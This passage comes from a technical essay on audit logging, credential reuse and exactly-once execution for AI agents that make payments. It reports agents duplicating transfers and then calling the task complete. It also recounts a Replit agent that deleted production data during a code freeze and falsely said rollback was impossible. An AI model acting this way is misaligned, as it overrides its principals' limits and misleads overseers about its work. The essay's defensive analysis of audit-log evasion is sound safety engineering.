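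This makes more sense for the job Vault was built to do. HashiCorp's *Filtering audit entries* says the aim is to log every request and response before the client receives secret material. If the request is to read a password, an error at step 5 serves that aim because the client never receives the password. But if the request changes something, withholding the response doesn't undo the change. A sample error message in HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* reports a failure to log the response to a request for a new certificate. Given the order of the steps, Vault had probably issued the certificate by then, but the client never received it.

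A refusal at step 3 is safe, but it may use up the transfer's token and waste the approval. HashiCorp says each request lowers a token's use count, whether or not the request succeeds.

If a request has less than five seconds left before its deadline, the code gives the log write a fresh five-second limit, so a slow payment doesn't lose its outcome record. However, the code checks only the deadline. If the user cancels while more time remains, the code may pass the cancellation on to the logging steps, which may not process a cancelled request, according to a comment in the code. Cancelling just after the money moved could then leave the log without an outcome.

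An auditor may also have trouble reading the entries. By default, Vault replaces most text in them with a keyed hash, a scrambled value that only someone with the key can reproduce, but leaves numbers readable. For a payment of 500 dollars to Bob, the log would show the number 500 and a hash in place of "Bob". To check who was paid, the auditor can have Vault hash "Bob" and compare the two values. Once an operator disables the audit device, Vault can no longer compute matching hashes, even if the operator enables the device again. The old log would still show the amount, but nobody could confirm who received it. An engineer can avoid this by exempting the payee's name from hashing.

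### Act first or log first

If the log and the payment service fail independently, an enforcement point that writes only one record per request can go wrong whether it writes that record before or after the transfer. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests, 1 log write in 100 fails, 2 transfers in 100 fail, and a failed transfer always returns a clear error.

- **It acts first, then logs.** 9,800 transfers go out, and 98 of them are missing from the log. An auditor who has only the log cannot find them.
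- **It logs first, then acts.** It refuses the 100 requests that it cannot log and records the other 9,900. Of these, 198 transfers then fail. Every transfer that happened is in the log, but so are 198 that did not, and the entries all look alike.
- **It logs before and after.** It again refuses 100 requests and writes 9,900 intent records. For 99 of these, it cannot write the outcome. The money moved in about 97 of the 99 cases, and the auditor knows exactly which 99 to ask the payment service about.

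With two records, an effect without a record becomes an intent without an outcome. The same holds for crashes. The table shows what the log contains after a crash at each of the four failure points, assuming that the enforcement point consumes the credential, writes any intent record, and then sends the call:

| Moment of the crash | Bob | Act, then log | Log, then act | Log before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
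| Before it consumes the credential | unpaid | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| After the intent record, before the call arrives | unpaid | no entry | entry | open entry |
| After the money moves, before the reply | paid | no entry | entry | open entry |
| After the reply, before the outcome record | paid | no entry | entry | open entry |
| No crash | paid | entry | entry | completed entry |

In the third column, a missing entry can hide a payment. In the fourth, an entry can describe a payment that never happened. (A crash between consuming the credential and writing the intent record leaves a spent credential and no entry, which is harmless because no call has gone out.)

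Keeping more records on the caller's side would not solve this, because the payment and the record are in different systems and there is always a moment when one exists without the other.

If Vault's audit log fails while Vault keeps running, an engineer learns more than after a crash. Vault records its own errors in a separate server log, including the failure to audit a response and the path of the request. From this the engineer can tell that Vault had finished processing the request, but not whether the transfer succeeded.

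Log failures are rarely independent. A full disk, for example, makes every write fail until someone clears it. If the log goes down at 14:00 and stays down, requests already in progress may lose their outcome records, but later ones should fail at step 3, before anything happens. Refusal therefore also limits the number of open entries to the number of requests in progress at 14:00, whereas a system that continues without a log has no such limit.

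The limit doesn't hold if only the response entry fails. HashiCorp describes system logs that reject an entry because it is too long, typically when the response lists many certificates. The shorter request entry is logged, so Vault performs the operation and then cannot log the result. Each retry repeats the operation and the logging failure, which is harmless for a listing but would be harmful for a transfer. Vault has an option to log only the number of items in such lists.

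### When audit devices fail

HashiCorp recommends at least two audit devices. Whether a second one helps depends on how the first one fails:

| State of the audit devices | What Vault does |
|---|---|
| One of two reports an error | continues, if the other saves the entry |
| One of two never finishes its write | leaves all requests waiting |
| All report errors | refuses the request or withholds the result |
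| None is enabled | works without an audit log |
| Filters on every device exclude the entry, with no fallback device | can process the request without logging it |

The second row comes from HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, written for an earlier version of Vault. HashiCorp considers such a hang unlikely with a local disk but possible across a network. A second device on another machine therefore protects against a failed disk but adds a new way for Vault to stop.

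When a full disk blocks a file device, operators can't fix the problem by adding another device, because the command to add one is a request to Vault. Vault can't process requests until someone frees space on the disk.

The fourth row is the easiest to overlook. Auditing is off when an operator first sets up Vault, and the code doesn't require requests to be logged if no audit device exists. An administrator can also disable the last device, so refusing requests protects against broken logs but not against someone with permission to turn logging off. Given the order of the steps, the log would end with the request to disable that device.

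Users have also reported that Vault kept running when they expected it to stop. In *Audit device throwing errors*, glisav saw the counters for failed audit writes rise on two versions while Vault kept answering requests. This may be less alarming than it looks, because the counters record failures of individual requests. One request can fail because its log entry is too long or arrives too fast for the system log, while others succeed.

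*Vault file audit log availability behaviour* reports a more worrying test, in which a user removed all access permissions from the log file and then deleted it, and Vault continued to read and write secrets. After a restart, Vault created a new, empty log file. Vault probably kept working because a program on a Unix-like system can keep writing to a file it already has open, even after someone deletes it. Its log writes would have succeeded, so it would not have refused requests, but the entries would have been lost when it closed the file. "Saved to at least one device" therefore means only that the write succeeded, and an auditor may still be unable to read the entry. A second copy on another machine would have survived, and a tamper-evident design would at least show that entries were missing.

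### Tokens that return from a snapshot

Operators back up Vault with snapshots, which are copies of its stored data. HashiCorp explains that restoring a snapshot overwrites the current data. That data includes tokens and their use counts, so tokens in the snapshot regain any uses consumed since it was taken, just as used resume keys came back in KeyKOS.

A short lifetime removes most of this risk. If a token expires after one minute, restoring last night's snapshot cannot make it valid again, whatever its use count. For longer-lived tokens, the operator can check the audit log, which is not part of the snapshot, and revoke every token used since the snapshot was taken.

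A bug reported in 2024 affects that last step. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as issue 28378 in Vault's public bug tracker. According to the issue's title, a single-use token used to create a snapshot reappears in the restored database and cannot be revoked.

The likely cause is that Vault revokes a token only after its last request has run. During that request, Vault sets the token's use count to −1 to mark the final use. If the request creates a snapshot, the snapshot contains the token marked this way but not yet revoked. Restoring the snapshot brings the token back, but the request that should have ended with its removal is already over.

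Zheng and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about agents restored from a saved state, treat the bug as evidence that spent credentials return in production systems. The bug's title supports this only in part, because it describes the return of a token's record but doesn't state that Vault would accept the token for another request. If Vault rejects tokens marked −1, the leftover record is harmless. Operators should test the version they run by creating a snapshot with a single-use token, restoring it on a test server, and trying the token again.

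Vault has also accepted used credentials without a restore. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-17* (2025) reports that people could reuse Vault's one-time login codes, such as those from a phone app. The fix, in version 1.20.1, makes Vault check code length strictly, which suggests that a used code with extra characters had been accepted as new. A server that keeps a list of used credentials has to compare them in exactly the form in which it accepts them.

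### The price of failing closed

A full log disk is enough to stop Vault, along with every program that needs a secret from it. GitLab, a company that makes software for programmers, encountered this problem while planning to use OpenBao, which also refuses requests it cannot log. GitLab's customers wanted copies of the audit log sent to their own servers. GitLab notes in a design record that if this stream were the only audit device, its failure could block requests.

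The terok-ai project, which runs agents in an isolated environment, takes the opposite approach. Its proxy adds credentials to the agents' requests. The developers write that "an audit write must never block or kill a credential-bearing request". If the disk is full, the proxy writes a warning and forwards the request anyway. The developers see forwarding as the proxy's main job and the log as an aid to later investigation.

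If the system refuses requests it cannot log, an attacker can stop the service by filling the disk. If it continues to accept them, an attacker can fill the disk and then act without leaving a record. HashiCorp gives this second danger as its reason for refusing requests.

In other systems, operators can usually choose whether a logging failure stops work. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, has an audit mode, blocking-strict, in which a request fails if the system cannot record its arrival. The request does not fail if the system cannot record the response, so Kubernetes fails closed only for the intent record. The Linux audit service can halt the machine when its disk is full. Control AU-5 in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST, requires organizations to alert staff when logging fails and to decide what else to do. Shutting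 the system down is an optional addition to the control.

For the transfer to Bob, failing closed is the better choice, because a payment that arrives an hour late usually does less harm than one that nobody can trace. But if the agent's task is to freeze a stolen bank card, waiting for a log disk could do far more harm than a missing record, and the bank can lift the freeze later. An operator could therefore set the rule separately for each tool, and let urgent, reversible actions go ahead with a record on a second machine or, if that is impossible, an alert to a person. Vault applies one rule to nearly all requests, so the enforcement point in front of it would have to make this distinction.

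## CapLease: one approval, repeated requests

Vault counts how often a client uses each token, but it does not record which approval a token stands for. If an agent loses the reply to a payment, Vault therefore cannot stop it from getting a second token for the same approval. Xu and colleagues call this failure semantic replay. CapLease is designed to prevent this by counting uses of the approval, however many tokens the system issues for it.

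Even without an attack, agents repeat requests when they revise a plan, retry after a timeout, hand work to another agent or resume after a crash. An ordinary program usually retries by sending the same message, which the receiver can recognize. A language model writes the request again, so the second version may have a different reference number or a differently formatted amount.

### What makes two requests the same

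CapLease gives each action an identity, σ, made up of the user it is for, the operation, the complete arguments and the resource it affects. For the transfer to Bob, these are the user's name, "transfer", "500 dollars to Bob" and the user's account. σ doesn't include the token's number, so an action repeated with a new token still counts as the same action.

The action identity alone would be too strict. A user who owes Bob 500 dollars in May and again in June wants two identical transfers. CapLease therefore also stores the confirmation event e, which is the authenticated act of approving what the screen displayed, and the budget b, which is the number of times the approval may be used:

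```
σ = (user, operation, arguments, resource)
α = (σ, e, b)
```

CapLease counts authorizations, written α. The June confirmation is a new e, so it creates a new authorization. If the agent only repeats its request in May, σ and e stay the same, so α does too.

CapLease stores the session, the task, the program that executes the call and the policy version separately, as context. This context restricts who may use the approval and where, but changing it doesn't create a new approval. If an agent restarts in a new session and asks again, its request still falls under the old approval.

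Two requests can look different but have the same effect. One might contain "500" and the other "500.00", or one might give Bob's name and the other his account number. For each tool, somebody has to write rules that convert equivalent requests to one standard form, and CapLease rejects ambiguous requests. Xu and colleagues tested such rules on 27 high-risk tools, with 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent pairs mistaken for different requests from 13.9% to 0.9%, and they never treated requests with different effects as the same.

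A missed match should not by itself pay Bob twice, because the issuer also checks that the user's confirmation belongs to the action in the request. The issuer would refuse the differently written request because no confirmation belongs to it. But the agent may then ask the user to confirm again, and a user who thinks the first attempt failed will probably agree. That second confirmation is a new e, so Bob gets 1,000 dollars even though every count is correct. To prevent this, the confirmation screen would have to show that an identical transfer is still open.

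### From Issued to Committed

A separate check, the Authority Gate, first decides whether the agent may take the action. CapLease then stores a record in a database, which the paper calls a ledger. The record contains σ, e, b, the context, a validity period and a permanent record number. The database accepts only one record for each pair of σ and e, so a repeated request returns the existing record and adds no new budget.

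The agent receives a manifest, an authenticated copy of the record. Copying the manifest doesn't allow extra uses, because the ledger holds the count. If the agent delegates the transfer to another agent, the ledger subtracts the delegate's budget from the first agent's, so the two agents cannot both pay Bob under an approval for one payment.

Each permitted use has a slot in the record, and each slot moves through three states:

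- **Issued.** The approval is available, and the user can still revoke it.
- **Prepared.** The executor, the program that makes the call, has claimed the slot and is about to contact the payment service. The ledger changes the state in one indivisible step, so if eight workers try to claim the slot at once, only one succeeds.
- **Committed.** The payment service has returned a receipt, and the ledger has checked it.

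When a slot becomes Prepared, the ledger gives it an idempotency key:

```
k = H(record, slot, tool)
```

H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the ledger can recover the key after a crash without relying on the agent's memory.

It also matters that the model doesn't choose the key. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave agents simulated services for billing, e-mail and similar jobs, and made their requests fail in controlled ways. In one set of runs, every tool accepted a key, and the agent repeated a request while the first copy was still on its way. None of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent the first copy without a key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In 2 more, the model made up a new key for the retry, both times causing a duplicate.

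The states also serve as audit records. Moving the slot to Prepared uses up the approval and records the intended action in a single database step, so a crash cannot leave one done without the other. The Committed state, with its receipt, records the outcome, and a slot that remains Prepared is an unresolved entry to investigate. However, CapLease covers only actions that the operator's policy classes as high-risk, so an operator who has to log every call needs another log for the rest.

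### The transfer after a lost reply

Suppose the reply to the transfer goes missing:

1. The user sees "transfer 500 dollars to Bob" and confirms it once.
2. The agent requests the transfer. The ledger creates record 7 with one slot, in the state Issued.
3. The executor presents the manifest. The ledger moves the slot to Prepared and computes k.
4. The executor sends the transfer with k. The payment service moves the money and stores k with the result, but the reply is lost.
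5. The agent gets a timeout and requests the transfer again. The ledger finds that σ and e match record 7 and returns that record.
6. The slot is already Prepared, so nobody can claim it again. The executor can only resume the open attempt, and it sends the transfer once more with the same k.
7. The payment service recognizes k and returns the first result. The ledger checks that the receipt carries k and moves the slot to Committed.

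Bob has 500 dollars, and the record is complete. If the first request had never reached the payment service, the executor would have done the same at step 6, and the payment service would have made the transfer then. The executor doesn't have to find out whether the first request arrived, which the caller often cannot determine alone.

The user can revoke an approval only while its slot is Issued. If the user presses "cancel" after step 3, recovery continues with the existing key, so the transfer may go out after the cancellation even if the first attempt never left the machine. Other designs hold back effects like this transfer until the whole workflow commits.

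### What the limit depends on

Xu and colleagues prove that CapLease keeps three numbers within the budget:

```
effects ≤ admissions ≤ issuances ≤ b
```

Issuances are the slots that the ledger makes available, admissions are the slots that an executor has claimed, and effects are the changes in the outside world. Issuances cannot exceed b, because each pair of σ and e has only one record, with at most b slots. Admissions cannot exceed issuances, because only one executor can claim each slot. Effects cannot exceed admissions, because all attempts for one slot carry the same key and the tool applies them only once. With a budget of 3, for example, Bob could receive three transfers under three different keys, and a retry of the second transfer would not use up the third.

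The proof assumes that:

- the rules for standard forms and the descriptions of the tools are correct;
- answering the same confirmation prompt twice produces the same e;
- the ledger survives crashes, never returns to an earlier state, and processes competing requests as if they came one at a time;
- nobody can forge a user's identity or a manifest;
- the tool applies all requests with the same k only once.

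Only the limit on effects needs the last assumption. If the payment service ignores k, the ledger still admits only one transfer, but step 6 pays Bob a second time. Xu and colleagues tested a tool of this kind, and it produced duplicates when an interruption came between the effect and the receipt. The guarantee the user cares about therefore depends on the payment company, which may have no part in CapLease.

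Wrong tool descriptions do more damage. If somebody describes the transfer tool as "read-only", the system treats the payment as harmless and doesn't require approval. With this error, 9,302 of 9,584 security test cases (97.1%) ended in an unsafe execution. Treating outside text as the user's had a similar effect, at 94.1%, while leaving out the organization's policy affected only 1.5%. Signing the descriptions stops an attacker from changing them later, but it doesn't correct errors they already contained when they were signed.

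### How often agents ask again

To measure how often agents repeat themselves, Xu and colleagues ran three families of models through 282 high-risk actions. Each action ended in four kinds of uncertainty, and they repeated everything three times, which makes 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of them, the agent made a request equivalent to its first:

| What happened to the first attempt | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
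|---|---|
| The acknowledgement was lost | 58.0% |
| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |
| All four together | 39.8% |

The figure ranged from 36% to 44% across model families. A system that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for each of these requests.

A repeated request does not always lead to a second payment, and newer models often avoid duplicating actions. Li tested nine models in September 2026, and the six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the runs in which an acknowledgement was lost. They usually checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. Li's instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates after faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger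 models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

The same six models duplicated the request in 56% of runs when the first one was still on its way, because the lookup found nothing yet. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a user who read only the report would not learn that Bob had been paid twice. A better model therefore makes the problem rarer, but the operator still needs to keep a count outside the model.

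### CapLease against other controls

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with other controls on 282 workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorized first action, a change to the arguments after approval, a request for a fresh token and a second use of the same token. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each fault got through:

| Control | Unauthorized action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
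|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Authority check alone | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counting alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 11.0 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PACT | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 100 |
| AIRGuard | 1.1 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CapLease with authority check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server ledger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard decide whether an agent may take an action. They aren't designed to count uses, which explains their scores of 100.

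The result for SUDP needs a qualification. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed the protocol in *SUDP* so that the agent never holds the payment key. A separate program, the custodian, stores the key in encrypted form. When the agent proposes the transfer, the custodian generates a one-time value. The user's device displays the transfer and signs it together with that value. The signed grant also contains a secret that the custodian needs to decrypt the payment key. The custodian deletes the one-time value, checks the signature and makes the transfer.

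In Xu and colleagues' test, a repeated request under SUDP received a fresh grant based on the old confirmation. But the protocol, as Yu and colleagues define it, requires a new signature for every new grant. The test result fits a system in which software signs for the user, as the protocol allows, and keeps treating one confirmation as sufficient. If a person signs, the agent can't get a second grant without asking, but the person sees the same transfer on their phone again and has to guess whether the first one went through.

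The server ledger in the last row uses the same database and steps as CapLease, but gives the executor a reference to the record instead of a manifest. It did as well as CapLease in every test, so an operator with one central database doesn't need a new kind of token. The manifest is useful mainly where several separate components have to inspect what the user approved.

Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 schedules that killed and restarted processes at twelve different points. No spent approval became usable again, and no action happened twice, provided the tool honoured the key. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, no count exceeded its budget. Legitimate requests could still use their whole budget, so the system did not stay within budget simply by refusing everything. The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

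A refusal can leave the agent stuck, though. In 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 when they got a bare refusal, 37 when they got a structured explanation, and 55 when the explanation also guided a new plan.

The work is a preprint, and its authors built both the prototype and the test harness. The crash tests are good evidence that the prototype follows its design, but they can't show how many real payment services honour keys or how often people make mistakes when describing tools.

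### Agents restored from a saved state

Many agent frameworks save the agent's state periodically so that an operator can return to an earlier point after an error. As with a KeyKOS checkpoint, a restore erases the agent's memory of later actions but doesn't undo their effects. After a KeyKOS restart, the payment service runs the same code and could send the bank the same key as before. A restored language model, however, writes a new request. If the model generates the reference number itself, the number will probably be different, and the bank will then treat the request as a new transfer.

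Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. Their simulated bank rejected a transfer if it had already received one with the same reference number. They saved the agent's state just before the transfer and restored it afterwards. All 10 restored runs made the transfer twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use token, the agent uses it, and someone then restores the agent to a point at which it still held the token. In tests, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted the spent token in 2 of 2 attempts, while a server that kept a record of used tokens rejected every attempt. Repeating the approved action is one danger, but the greater one is that the restored agent could present the token for a different action, which the manager never approved.

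These samples are small. The difference between ten out of ten and none out of ten is unlikely to be chance. But all the runs used one model, one framework and a simulated bank, so the rate elsewhere could be lower. The two token attempts show only that the fault is possible, which already follows from how the server checks tokens.

Restoring a saved session does not always repeat an action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) reports a live test in which an agent charged a customer once, and a new process that restored the session did not charge again. The saved session presumably already contained the completed charge, whereas Zheng and colleagues saved the state before the transfer. In another test from *Resume Means Resume*, a person approved an action at a checkpoint, and the tool ran once with the value 10. When somebody resumed from the checkpoint again with an edited decision, the framework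 ignored the edit and ran the tool again with the value 10.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that enforces exactly-once execution of tool calls. Users had reported tools that ran again after a run resumed, e-mails sent twice and repeated charges. Some reports concern less serious faults, such as duplicate requests to the model, so the survey shows that repetition is common but does not measure how often it costs anyone money.

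Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log and distinguishes details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers, from details that express the intention, such as the payee. The program then does one of three things:

- If the new call means the same as a logged one, it returns the stored answer without running the tool.
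- If the call differs in substance, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, it warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker. Another problem is that the log would contain no answer to return if a reply were lost. Unlike CapLease, ACRFence would need no handwritten rules for each tool, but writing them seems worth the effort for payments, where a wrong match costs money.

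CapLease should also stop most repeats after a restore, because its ledger is not part of the agent's saved state. The restored agent would ask for the transfer under the old confirmation and get the old record. But if the saved state is older than the confirmation, the agent may ask the user to confirm again, and the ledger would accept the answer as a new approval.

### Where other designs keep the count

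Several designs from 2026 limit agents without counting uses of an approval. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent a signed, short-lived token for each approved call. In its banking example, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and has a budget of one call. The token states the initial budget, and a gateway in front of the tools tracks what remains, so copying the token doesn't increase the budget.

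Before AgentCap issues a token, it checks, for example, that the agent has taken the required earlier steps and that the payee's name comes from a trusted source. It doesn't check whether the same transfer has already gone out. If the reply is lost and the agent asks again, Bob's name is still in the user's instructions, so the request can pass the same checks and get a new token with a new budget. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also don't specify whether the gateway's count survives a crash. If it doesn't, the token's 30-second lifetime limits the damage.

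AgentCap creates each decision and its audit record in the same branch of the code, so a programmer can't forget the logging call in one branch. It also puts the record's number into each token before signing the token, so an auditor can trace a token back to its decision.

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) proposes a token that is valid for seconds and for one declared action. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and has no official standing. The enforcement point keeps a record of the tokens it has received and refuses requests if that record is unavailable. It tracks only tokens, so it doesn't detect when a new token is issued for an approval that has already been used.

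Coetzee requires a signed receipt for each decision that a system reports, including refusals, and the receipt must distinguish a rule violation from an outage. The operator must decide in advance whether to refuse requests or store receipts locally while the log is unreachable. The receipts cover the decision to permit the transfer but not the bank's answer, so they are intent records.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime, built in Lean 4, that logs every tool call before starting it and starts each logged call only once. It stores each agent's history in Git, which tracks versions of files, as a log that only the runtime can add to. If the process stops unexpectedly, the next process finds the open entries and closes them as it would close an interrupted call.

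For the transfer to Bob, L3M thus guarantees an intent record, provided Git keeps what the runtime saved, but it does not guarantee a single payment. Eisenach and colleagues state that after a crash between an effect and the record of its result, the outside service may have to reconcile the call or repeat it safely. L3M stores a budget where the agent can't change it, but this budget counts model calls, not payments.

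Rewinding an agent in L3M doesn't delete anything from the log. The runtime adds an entry for the rewind and from then on leaves the rewound entries out of the model's input. If an operator rewinds the agent to a point before the transfer to Bob, the log still records the transfer, but the model's input no longer includes it, so the model may request the transfer again. An auditor would find both transfers. To prevent the second, the enforcement point would have to check new requests against the whole log, including the entries hidden from the model.

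The designs differ most in what they count:

| Design | What it counts | Where it keeps the count | How Bob could still be paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLease and server ledger | uses of an approval | central database | the payment service ignores the key, or the user confirms again |
| SUDP | uses of a signed grant | custodian | the user or the signing software signs again |
| AgentCap | calls under one token | gateway | the agent gets a new token |
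| SPT-Txn | tokens already seen | enforcement point | the agent gets a new token |
| L3M | calls to the model | Git storage that the agent cannot write | the model repeats the request |
| ACRFence (not built) | logged irreversible calls | log between agent and tools | the comparing model fails to recognize the repeat |

An operator might restore any of these stores from a backup. SUDP's one-time values expire within minutes, so restoring an old backup of the custodian does little harm. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody restores an old ledger, but a restore can bring spent tokens back, as Vault's snapshots show.

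The key would still offer some protection in CapLease. If record 7 was already in the backup, the restored slot might be Issued again, but it would produce the same k, and a payment service that still had k stored would not pay again. If the user's approval came after the backup, record 7 would be gone. A repeated request would create a new record, probably with a different number and therefore a different key, and the service would pay Bob twice. An engineer could close this gap by computing the record number from σ and e, so that the new record would have the same key as the lost one.

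## Atomix and Cordon: holding back effects until a workflow commits

CapLease limits how often an approved action can happen, but it can't prevent damage from a single action. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held his live business data.

### The deleted database at Replit

The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Apparently nothing outside the model enforced either restriction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The agent therefore had the authority to delete live data while working on a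 test version. A single-use credential would not have prevented this, because one deletion was enough to destroy the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his later post, in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The accounts differ on the method, but in both he got the data back and the agent was wrong. An engineer should therefore not rely on the model to identify which actions can be undone.

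A rollback can also remove evidence. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of a rollback that covers both database changes and "AI conversation context". If the conversation were the only record of the deletion, restoring the data this way would erase that record too. The audit log has to be stored somewhere a rollback doesn't affect.

Fortune reports that Masad announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most reliable of the three for this kind of accident because it takes away the agent's authority over live data. But some agents have to change live data to do their jobs, and for them the choice is between holding an action back and undoing it afterwards.

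Few designs offer the second option. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions and found that 27 offered any form of rollback. That count combines reverting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey describes the last kind as rarer still.

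### Transactions and sagas

Databases avoid half-finished work by grouping operations into transactions. Either all the operations in a transaction take effect (the transaction commits) or none do (it aborts). Transactions work badly for long jobs, because one that waits minutes for an airline to answer can hold up everyone else who needs the same data.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into short transactions and gives each one a compensation, another transaction meant to undo its effect. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first. Other people can see intermediate results while the saga runs, and there is no good compensation for an e-mail that someone has already read.

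The alternative is staging, in which the system holds an effect back until it knows that the whole workflow should go ahead.

### How Atomix settles a booking

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine staging and compensation. Their system separates running a tool from settlement, the point at which its effect becomes final. Each tool has an adapter, a small piece of code that states which resources a call touches and which class its effect belongs to:

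| Class of effect | When the tool runs | After an abort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | immediately | Atomix compensates | refundable flight |
| Reversible with cost | immediately | Atomix compensates, but the fee is lost | hotel with a cancellation fee |
| Bufferable | at commit | Atomix discards the planned change | change to data in memory |
| Irreversible | at commit | Atomix discards the call | e-mail, money transfer |

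In the paper's main example, an agent books a holiday and sends a confirmation e-mail. Suppose that the user has set a budget and that the operator has added a check of the total price:

1. Atomix opens a transaction. The agent reserves the flight and the hotel, and both providers return real confirmations.
2. The agent calls the e-mail tool. The adapter holds the message and returns an acknowledgement that it is queued.
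3. The orchestrator, the software that runs the agent's workflow, waits for all open calls to finish and then seals the transaction. Atomix aborts the transaction if anything tries to add another effect after that.
4. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is still open.
5. The operator's check runs on the complete list of effects. If the total is within budget, Atomix commits, which makes the reservations final and sends the e-mail.
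6. If the total is too high, Atomix aborts. It discards the e-mail and cancels the hotel and the flight, with later steps first where they depend on earlier ones.

After the abort, the user has lost the hotel's cancellation fee, but nobody has received the e-mail about the holiday. If a saga had sent that e-mail at step 2, it could only have compensated by sending an apology.

The paper classifies transfers as irreversible, so the transfer to Bob belongs in that class. Atomix also has an optional class for services with a known outcome, such as payment services that accept idempotency keys. Calls in this class run immediately and have no compensation written for them. A key prevents a second payment but doesn't reverse the first, so if an engineer chose this class for the transfer, Bob could keep the money after the workflow aborts.

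Several of the paper's sample adapters include the attempt's sequence number in the key, so a retry gets a new key. If a payment adapter did this, a retry could make the bank pay Bob again. Deriving the key from the approval, as CapLease does, avoids this.

### The progress check

Step 4 matters when several agents work on the same booking. Atomix numbers the work in order, and these numbers are called epochs. It also keeps a number for each resource, the frontier, which shows how far work on that resource has been completed. A transaction T may commit only if

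```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)   for every resource r that T read or may change
```

where e(T) is the highest epoch among T's reads and effects. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to e only when every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has committed or aborted.

Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel booking in epoch 4 while another is changing the booking's dates in epoch 7. The date change has to wait until the cancellation has finished. Each resource also has a version counter that goes up with every committed change. If the cancellation commits, the counter rises from 12 to 13. The second agent planned its change from version 12, so Atomix aborts the change and schedules a retry from the current state. Without this check, the second agent could change the dates of a cancelled booking.

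The check depends on the orchestrator raising the frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator raise it too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials. When the orchestrator never raised it, every transaction waited.

### What the tests of Atomix found

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 handle 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and made a share of the tool calls fail. They counted a task as clean if it succeeded without duplicates or leftover effects. In a separate test, they aborted 500 workflows that each included an e-mail and counted how many e-mails went out anyway. The same test harness contained simplified versions of older methods:

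| Method | Clean tasks, 10% of calls fail | Clean tasks, 30% of calls fail | E-mails sent despite abort, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

At the higher fault rate, Atomix completed 17 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, too small a difference to separate them in the recovery test. The e-mail test does show a difference, because replaying the workflow can send the message again. All the methods delivered all 500 e-mails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't reach zero unwanted e-mails by blocking everything.

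Two older methods also let no e-mail through, but one needed about 50 lines of code per tool and the other about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix added 7.7 microseconds to each step, which is negligible next to a call that takes at least tens of milliseconds. When four agents worked on overlapping orders, runs without transactions broke the order rules about five times each, while 100 runs with Atomix had no recorded violations.

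The zeros depend on correct adapters. When the engineers gave the e-mail the wrong effect class, 300 of the 500 messages went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether a workflow is valid. In one test it committed all 22 invalid workflows, and with a separate check in place it committed none. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once effects across several machines.

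### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

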